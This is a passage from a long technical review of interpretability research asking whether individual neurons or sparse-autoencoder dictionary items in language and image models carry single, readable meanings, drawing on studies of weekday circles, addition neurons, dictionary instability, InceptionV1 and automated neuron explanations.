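If the weekday circle is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should have meanings such as "late on Monday". Engels and colleagues found some support for this when adding "very early" or "very late" to a prompt moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

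They moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching between seven states. They also used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which make the model predict an hour. Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted the days about as much as phrases about time did, so the small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw may have little to do with time.

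When a prompt contained "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the days. This suggests that the points between two days don't represent uncertainty about which day is meant.

These results suggest that a list of seven separate features describes weekdays quite well. Such a list is compatible with the circle, because taking the position along Monday's direction, subtracting 0.7 and applying ReLU gives 0.3 for Monday and 0 for every other day. Weekdays may be an unusually favourable case, though, since there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested continuous properties such as colour. Character counts are probably closer to continuous. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact count, the typical error was about five characters, so neighbouring counts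 overlap far more than neighbouring days do.

### Addition with 28 neurons

Llama 3.1 8B also does not work out its answers on the weekday circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

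The team showed this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or occasionally 114. The model had evidently computed the sum before converting it into a month.

The model represents the sum itself on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, a sum s has an angle of 360° × s/T. For "four hours after 18:00" the sum is 22, so its angle on the circle with period 10 is 72 degrees, after two full turns. The sums 2, 12 and 32 have the same angle on that circle, but can be distinguished by using the circles with larger periods. The smaller periods make the result more precise. When the team removed the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even,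 the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. The team chose them because their output vectors lie largely in the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 include all the neurons important for months and weekdays, and all those important for hours except one outlier, which the team ignored.

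The neurons' gated design helps explain how they add. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons detect one of the two numbers with the gate and the other with the up projection, then combine them by multiplying the two outputs. The neurons for odd and even sums have almost identical output vectors, but one always has negative activations, so they push the result in opposite directions.

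These results support parts of both the neuron view and its rivals. The model computes a curved quantity with a small group of neurons that people can understand, rather than with a pattern spread over the whole layer. But no neuron stands for "14" or "February", because the answer depends on the sum of several neurons' contributions. One neuron with period 10 behaves similarly for seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, because the sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in the same digit. Someone who read these examples without noticing the shared digit might call the neuron polysemantic.

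Engels and colleagues had concluded that the circles of days and months were the basic units of computation in these tasks. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the weekday circle seems to store the starting day, while the calculation seems to use number circles. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. They studied only one model, so other models may calculate differently.

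### Dictionaries that change with the starting weights

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights. If it uncovered a list of features that already existed in the model, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched each item in one dictionary with a similar item in the other, and called the item shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The match had to hold both for the direction that detects the item and for the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

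Only 42% of the items were shared between dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, which had a larger dictionary. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the items in a typical one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched items had clear meanings, so a researcher who trained only one dictionary would miss some readable features.

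The type of autoencoder strongly affects how consistent the dictionaries are. The older design, which Bricken and colleagues used, penalises the total activity of the items. It gave more consistent dictionaries than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of items active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for GPT-2, but there the older design also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

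Their main experiment used 96 dictionaries of the newer type. On average, an item had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half of the items recurred in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the models and dictionary sizes differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that items add.

The unstable items also mattered less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them made little difference, even when the team removed four times as many unstable items as stable ones to allow for their being active less often. The unstable items tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the items were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

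Although the unstable items differed between runs, they occupied much the same region of the activation space. Curved features are one possible explanation. Suppose one run's dictionary covers a circle with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might choose 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both dictionaries can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, using at most two items at a time. But each direction in one is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so the two dictionaries would share no items by the usual threshold.

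In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the instability arises in this way. In their experiments, autoencoders typically broke curved features into fragments. Some items covered a small range of values, and others overlapped. They suggest looking for groups of items that tend to be active together, or tend not to be, instead of interpreting items one at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their own results don't show that every unstable item has this cause.

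Instability is therefore mainly an argument against treating the items of one dictionary as the model's features. It doesn't apply directly to neurons, which are part of the model and stay the same however many dictionaries researchers train. Retraining the model would change its neurons, though, and Bricken and colleagues found that the neurons of two small transformers matched less closely than the dictionary items did.

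### Items that split and merge

Researchers also have to choose how many items a dictionary has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would provide a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They inserted items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some items improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others repeated information that the smaller dictionary already had, and made the reconstruction worse until the team removed the original items that overlapped with them.

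Larger dictionaries added items and divided broad ones, but some of their items also combined several items from smaller dictionaries, so they were not just more detailed versions of the same list. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 items, broke an "Albert Einstein" item into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Such parts are informative but incomplete. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, but the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

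The training objective encourages such combinations because it favours having few active items. It therefore favours one "Einstein" item over separate items for science, Germany and fame, whether or not the model itself treats Einstein as a unit. This makes the result a stronger objection to sparse autoencoders than to features in general. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique and complete list exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

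### Readable items in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a dictionary can be trusted because its items are easy to interpret. They trained autoencoders on models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing about language, so the autoencoders' items shouldn't correspond to learned features.

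The team used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote an explanation of each item and then used it to judge whether a highlighted token activated the item. The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. Scores dropped to about chance only in a control experiment that used a trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

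A random network can do well on this test because it still treats the same token consistently. An item that responds to the word "coffee" is easy to explain, even if the network has only passed the word along. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' items were mostly tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features.

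This is a problem for the scoring method, and it doesn't show that trained models lack features. Other tests can tell trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random version of GPT-2, far fewer items recurred between runs, though some explanations still scored well. People who audit neurons with automatic explanations could use the same kind of control, since a high score may only mean that a neuron responds to a particular word.

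### Whether networks have clean parts at all

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed a more radical challenge in 2025, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce networks in which several unconnected parts do the same job (fracture), while a single part affects things that ought to vary separately (entanglement). If this were true throughout a model, then describing it in terms of neurons, directions or dictionary items would make it seem more orderly than it is.

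Their evidence came from tiny networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some of these networks came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The team trained other networks by the usual method to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures, but changing one weight in a bred network could alter something meaningful, such as how far the skull's mouth opened, while similar changes in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture.

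It is hard to draw conclusions about language models from this, because a network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing mouths in a reusable way, whereas a language model has to handle enormous numbers of related cases. Llama's addition neurons are a counterexample to fracture, since the same small group handles plain numbers, hours, weekdays and months. But the model doesn't share everything between tasks. Feucht and colleagues found that it answered 82% of month questions correctly for intervals of up to a year, yet could not do the equivalent arithmetic when asked for a sum modulo 12.

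Holism about meaning gives a different, philosophical reason to doubt that meaning comes in separate pieces. It holds that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they give words with similar meanings nearby vectors. Learned dictionaries suggest an alternative, in which "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that holism survives this challenge, provided that the features are countable. That condition makes the argument hard to use for people who think there is no definite set of features to count.

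Holism suggests that the similarities between representations might stay fixed even if lists of features don't. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that the similarity of two words depends on the space chosen to represent them. Grindrod answers by comparing each word's nearest neighbours. The same words can be close to "king" in two spaces with different coordinates, or even different numbers of dimensions. Similarly, two dictionaries with few items in common can preserve the same distances between activations if both reconstruct the activations well.

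Those distances don't fully describe a network, however, because the effect of the non-linear function depends on which axes the neurons lie along, and the distances don't. Holism is a theory of what words mean, and it leaves open whether a network also has definite parts that do particular jobs, as the 28 addition neurons seem to.

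## How clean the neurons of image models are

The neuron claim is unsettled for image models as well as language models. Researchers have disagreed about image neurons since at least 2013. Nanda thought the claim was mostly true of InceptionV1, but some of the best-known evidence against readable neurons comes from that model.

### Neurons against random directions

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned interpreting image classifiers one unit at a time. They collected the images that most activated single units in a classifier's last feature layer, then did the same for random mixtures of the layer's units. The images for a mixture seemed to have as much in common with each other as the images for a single unit did. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole.

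*Network Dissection* (2017) took this conclusion as the default assumption in its rotation test on AlexNet, an early image classifier. After a random rotation, the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, although the layer had lost no information.

The results differ partly because the two papers used different tests. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that scored highest. A random mixture of neurons often reaches its highest values when one heavily weighted neuron is extremely active, so these images may well look alike. *Network Dissection* used a larger set of activations and checked whether they matched the outline of a concept across many images. It also counted how many different concepts were matched, so a set of mixtures that all matched "sky" would have scored badly even if each was readable. I put more weight on the rotation test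 in *Network Dissection* and treat the 2013 result mainly as a warning about relying on top-activating examples.

Many of AlexNet's neurons were not interpretable, even by a generous standard. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted a unit as interpretable if paid raters accepted a short description of its top image patches. Of the 1,376 units, 882 (64%) met this standard. The share was lowest in the second layer, at 49%, and highest in the last convolutional layer, at 76%.

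### Cats, cars and dogs

The most famous unreadable neuron, in a late layer of InceptionV1, responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to the original description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

*What are polysemantic neurons* considers whether the neuron detects a property that cats and cars share, such as "sleekness". If it detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the article, researchers tried experiments of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron.

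The other famous case is a car detector that connects to neurons in the next layer that mainly seem to detect dogs. This is superposition only if a later part of the network can recover the information that a car is present. Suppose a car weakly activates four neurons, each of which responds strongly to a different kind of dog. A later neuron that activates only when all four are active would respond to cars but not to any single dog. Olah and Cammarata believed that InceptionV1 stored information about cars in roughly this way.

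*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. Olah and colleagues saw two possible solutions. Researchers might "unfold" a trained network so that each feature had its own unit, or they might train networks without polysemantic neurons in the first place.

### The missing curve detectors

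Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features that a single neuron mixes together. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on five early layers of InceptionV1. One of these layers contains the curve detectors, probably the best-understood neurons in any image model.

Gorton repeated the 2020 team's test with drawn curves. Some dictionary items behaved much like the known curve neurons. Others responded to in-between orientations that no single neuron responded to strongly.

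This may be less of a problem for the neuron view than it sounds. Orientation is continuous, and a direction that adds two neighbouring curve neurons together will respond most strongly to orientations between theirs. The dictionary may just have divided the range of orientations more finely than the neurons do.

Some of Gorton's other examples are harder to explain in this way. The dictionary split one early neuron, which Olah's team had been unable to categorise, into items for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. Another neuron detected boundaries but responded more strongly to those with fur on one side, and the dictionary separated general boundaries from furry ones.

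A third neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The dictionary described it mainly with three items: one for each orientation, and one that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the combined item was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the combined item became weaker and the single-orientation items became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the dictionary's description of the neuron depends on a penalty the researcher chooses.

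Gorton presented these as examples and didn't try to measure how common they are. The first dictionaries also covered only part of each of the two deepest layers studied, because InceptionV1 divides those layers into branches that process patches of different sizes. When Gorton trained a dictionary on all the branches of one layer, many items drew on neurons in several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers as well.

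### Asking people to match images

In most of this work, the researchers judged whether a neuron made sense. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) instead tested more than 1,900 paid online participants who had no stake in the answer. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine image models.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. Guessing would score 50% on average.

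The team tested whether larger and newer models have more readable units. Larger models might, because having more units reduces the need for features to share them. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt model with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

Model size made no practical difference. When the reference images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below InceptionV1, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. Images generated by feature visualisation helped participants less than photographs did.

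Participants who recognise the pattern in 60% of trials and guess in the rest would score 80%, because half of their guesses would be right. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the units are readable. A unit with more than one meaning can also get a high score. The reference photographs for the cat-and-car neuron would probably include both cats and cars, and a participant could easily match a new photograph of a car to them.

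The scores also depended on using extreme examples. For two of the models, the team repeated the test with new images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with generated images. The activations had a smooth, single-peaked distribution, which gave no obvious sign that the weaker responses belonged to a separate category. People could often recognise what a unit responded to most, but they understood its overall behaviour much less well.

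### Neurons against learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a similar task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to compare single neurons with directions spread over many neurons. They tested 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 participants, 392 of whom completed the experiments successfully.

For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and trained a dictionary of ten directions on the whole layer's activations for those images. The dictionary rebuilt each set of activations by adding the directions in different amounts, never subtracting. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. Half of the comparison used images chosen by the neuron's activation, and the other half used images chosen by the direction's activation.

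Participants could sometimes answer correctly without identifying the pattern. If the contrasting images all show monkeys, for example, a participant may only need to reject the new image that contains a monkey. Two of the three experiments therefore used contrasting images with subjects similar to those in the strongly activating images.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
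| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions were easier to recognise than the neurons in every comparison. After the same correction for guessing, participants recognised the pattern in about 52% of trials for ResNet50's neurons and 70% for its directions when the images had similar subjects. The directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend. The directions also affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

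This is the best evidence here that image neurons are not the cleanest units available, but it doesn't show how much of a neuron's behaviour the directions explain. For each neuron, the team selected the direction that captured the most common pattern among its top images. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, a direction for cats would look cleaner but wouldn't explain the response to cars. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that their control for subject matter was only partly successful, and that dictionaries trained on a full layer's activity might give different results.

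ResNet50 was significantly more readable than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but not when they judged neurons. Its directions were spread over more neurons on average than VGG16's, which suggests that neuron scores could understate how orderly some models are. This may weaken comparisons of architectures based on Zimmermann and colleagues' results.

### A V shape and a front view

Cammarata argues in the 2026 essay that the two famous examples from InceptionV1 were mistakes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and cars.

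*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives a fuller account and attributes the earlier misreading partly to feature visualisation. InceptionV1's training data contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur could appear in the generated image even if the neuron responded mainly to a shape.

Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to how real images activate the neuron. They also looked for the images that suppress it most. Fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activated the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

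Unexpected examples like these are fairly good evidence for a shared property, and the "sleekness" test turned up none. They also conflict with the claim that only cats and cars activate the neuron. Drawings would be a stricter test, as they were for curve detectors. If the new reading is right, a plain V should activate the neuron, and the response should weaken as the V becomes rounder. The new reading also needs to explain the cat legs in the original description.

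According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Cars photographed from the front fit this description, and so do many dogs. Cammarata's team used ablations and traced the effects of small changes through the network. They concluded that information about cars passes through these neurons to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

This differs from superposition because no later neuron has to recover "car" from an arbitrary combination of dog neurons. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination" and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. If this is correct, the original example of superposition in a real network was not superposition. The evidence from language models, such as the Arabic-script direction that matched none of 512 neurons, doesn't depend on that example.

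### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata's larger claim is about training networks without polysemantic neurons, the second solution Olah and colleagues had hoped for. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. 雷峰网 gives an earlier estimate of about 5%. Cammarata changed the architecture, using improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

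Cammarata thinks the original architecture made the late layers overflow, and that weak tools made them look even worse. Weak tools can't be the whole explanation, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Cammarata says even its least readable neurons expanded during training to cover related things, through recursive generalization.

However, neurons in newer architectures aren't always clean. *PURE* (2024) found polysemantic units in ResNets, which came after InceptionV1 and have shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train. The method separates a unit's meanings by identifying the different circuits in earlier layers that activate it.

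The results for ConvNeXt are even harder to reconcile. 雷峰网 reports that over 99% of last-layer neurons in modern designs such as ConvNeXt were readable, and that Cammarata thinks better models are easier to interpret. But ConvNeXt scored below InceptionV1 in the human tests, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between a model's accuracy and how well people understood its units from photographs.

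The difference may be partly due to which units they examined. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from throughout each network. In ConvNeXt, some of these units don't come directly after a non-linear function, so there is less reason to expect them to have a meaning individually. The standard also differed, since their participants had to predict a unit's response from a handful of images, while Cammarata's team could investigate a neuron with improved visualisations and automated agents.

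The last layer is also a favourable place to look for clean neurons. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and sorts images into 1,000 classes, so it has about one neuron per class. A case where neurons are scarce would be a better test of superposition.

Cammarata reduced the layer that contains the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 雷峰网, all ten neurons were readable but broader than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors. Cammarata counts the result as evidence against superposition.

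But superposition wouldn't necessarily produce unrelated mixtures here. It requires far fewer active features than neurons, and features in early layers are often active. The curve detector that Cammarata studied in 2020 was active in 11% of cases. If all 480 features in the layer were active that often, about 53 would be active at once, far too many for ten neurons to keep apart. The network might then perform best by keeping a few broad features and dropping the rest. Removing neurons from a layer with much rarer features would be a more informative test.

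雷峰网 adds that dictionary items responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that some features found by sparse autoencoders are artefacts. Gorton had reported cleaner items from the same layer. A blind comparison of both sets, including their weak activations, could help settle the disagreement.

For now, the case for the retrained networks rests on judgements by Cammarata and colleagues, who also developed the hypothesis. The two November follow-ups, by Tigges and colleagues and by inneratom-ai, studied language models, so they don't replicate the image results. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. At that rate, an independent test of 1,024 last-layer neurons would cost less than $4,000.

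### What carries over to language models

The image results are a reason to be careful with old figures for language models, because both the architecture and the tools can change how readable neurons seem. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a similar effect in transformers, where a different activation function raised the share of MLP neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%. Shone and Dunlap find that transformer neurons also look cleaner when researchers examine what the neurons add to the output instead of only what activates them.

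But the SoLU summary also warns that the change may have hidden other features, some of which were already hard to interpret. So a network's neurons can become easier to read even if some of the features it uses have no neuron of their own.

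## How many language-model neurons have one meaning

Published estimates of the share of language-model neurons with a single meaning range from about 2%, for GPT-2 in 2023, to about 90%, for the neuron poles of a Qwen model in 2026. The studies tested different models. They also looked at different activations, accepted different kinds of explanation and used different baselines, so the same neuron could pass one study's test and fail another's.

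### One unit, three apparent meanings

Some early evidence against readable neurons came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran several collections of sentences through the model and read the ten sentences in each that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear but probably wrong meaning for the unit.

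Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

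Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and because each collection occupies its own region of vector space. Similarly, the ten easternmost houses in a city probably look alike because they are close together, but those in another city would look different, because being in the east doesn't determine a house's style. The team also found that some words became steadily more common or steadily less common as a unit's activation rose. In the novels, 27% of the unit-word pairs they checked showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

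This is weaker evidence about neurons than it may seem, because the units were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence. That vector belongs to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status in theory, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might have done better. Shone and Dunlap still list the paper among the findings that led researchers away from neurons. The paper's warning about relying on one collection of text applies to neurons too, because any unit's top examples depend on the text searched.

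### Two minutes per neuron

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to build transformers with more readable MLP neurons, so they used a quick test of readability. A rater saw about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The raters belonged to the team but didn't know which model each neuron came from. They judged 60 neurons from each of several models with 1 to 64 layers. In ordinary transformers, about 35% of the neurons passed.

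The team then replaced the usual activation function with a new one, SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's weighted sums into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest sums getting most of the total. Each neuron's activation is its sum multiplied by its share. If four neurons have sums of 4, 1, 4 and 1, their activations are about 2, 0, 2 and 0. A single 4 among zeros stays close to 4, but four 1s shrink to 0.25 each. This activation function therefore weakens any feature that is spread equally across many neurons.

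SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, as we would expect if ordinary models rely on features spread over many neurons. Adding a normalisation step, which scales a layer's activations back up when they are all small, restored the performance. The team suspects that this step also lets the model keep spread-out features as small activations.

The rise to about 60% held in models with up to 40 layers. With 64 layers, only 42% passed, compared with 33% in the ordinary model of that size. That is about 25 neurons against 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

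The results also depended heavily on the raters' standards. Two raters passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons, while a third passed only about 20%. When the team discussed this afterwards, the third rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which was designed to suppress weak activations.

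### Explanations written and scored by GPT-4

Examining every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, would take one person over 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and found the five that most activated each neuron. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

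Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. A later study counts 1,700, or 0.6%. Cammarata's figure of about 1.7% evidently comes from a looser standard.

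A neuron with one meaning can still get a low score if GPT-4 explains it poorly or makes poor predictions from a good explanation. OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations, and that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, though theirs also scored low. A careful researcher could probably have explained more neurons than these scores suggest.

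The method also did not account for a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The explanation "active on full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron made a capital letter more likely or helped to count sentences.

### Errors in the best explanations

High scores could be misleading too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing phrases that fitted each explanation and searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron.

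On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. For example, GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to four-digit years. The neuron was active on "1959" in one test sentence but not on "2003" in another.

Explanations like this could still get high scores because the test used so few excerpts. For each neuron, GPT-4 made predictions for five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If it appears in one excerpt in 1,000, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The explanation would usually get a perfect score, although half of what it describes doesn't activate the neuron.

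Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so a neuron with a maximum of 10 would count as active on a phrase that gave 0.01. Their error rates are therefore a good reason to doubt that the explanations fully describe a neuron, but they don't show that the explanations were wrong about the strongest activations.

They also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. For a neuron said to represent years, they gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation for another year. If the model used the neuron to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. But the test was very demanding, because it changed only one neuron at a time. Llama's arithmetic on months depends on a group of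 28 neurons, and changing one neuron in such a group might have little effect even if researchers understood that neuron perfectly.

### Sorting activations by circuit

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues examined a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, focusing more on what its neurons do. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each MLP layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts. A router activates a few experts for each token, and one more group, the shared expert, is always active.

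The team tested for three problems that could have made neurons poor units of analysis. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable function, respond strongly to more kinds of input than a short description could cover, or behave too irregularly for anyone to predict.

To find out which activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gave the correct next token would fall by about 6%.

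On ordinary text, then, most weak activations have very little effect, even in combination. This gives researchers a reason to ignore them, which earlier studies had often done just for convenience. It also counts against the idea that the model typically spreads important information thinly over thousands of neurons.

But this test doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron could be important on only one token in a hundred and respond to five unrelated things on those tokens. An average can also hide rare failures. A rise of 0.06 could mean slightly worse predictions on every token, or a rise of 6 on one token in a hundred, where the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 400.

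To count each neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit around it, meaning the earlier neurons that activate it and the later ones that use its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Suppose a neuron responds to "Paris" in both travel guides and fashion magazines. The two kinds of text belong to one mode if the same earlier neurons activate the neuron and the same later ones use its output, and to separate modes if different neurons are involved.

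Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. The others had a few modes that the team could interpret. This approach relies less on people's judgement of which meanings seem related, which is the most subjective part of earlier audits. It is still partly subjective, because someone has to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode.

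Weighting modes by their effect can also leave a rare meaning out of the count. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which may have almost no effect on average but still matter a great deal in a weather report. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claims only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can capture.

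### What the descriptions can predict

Finally, the team had AI agents investigate neurons by experiment and describe them in words. They tested the descriptions in several ways.

For detection, a judge model used a description of the neuron to decide whether a passage would activate it, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because most neurons are strongly active on only a small fraction of text.

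Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is strongly active. In 100,000 passages, the neuron is strongly active in 100, and the judge finds 95 of them. The judge also picks 5% of the other 99,900, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 predicted activations, or about 2%, are real. If the neuron were strongly active in 3% of passages, about 37% of the predicted activations would be real.

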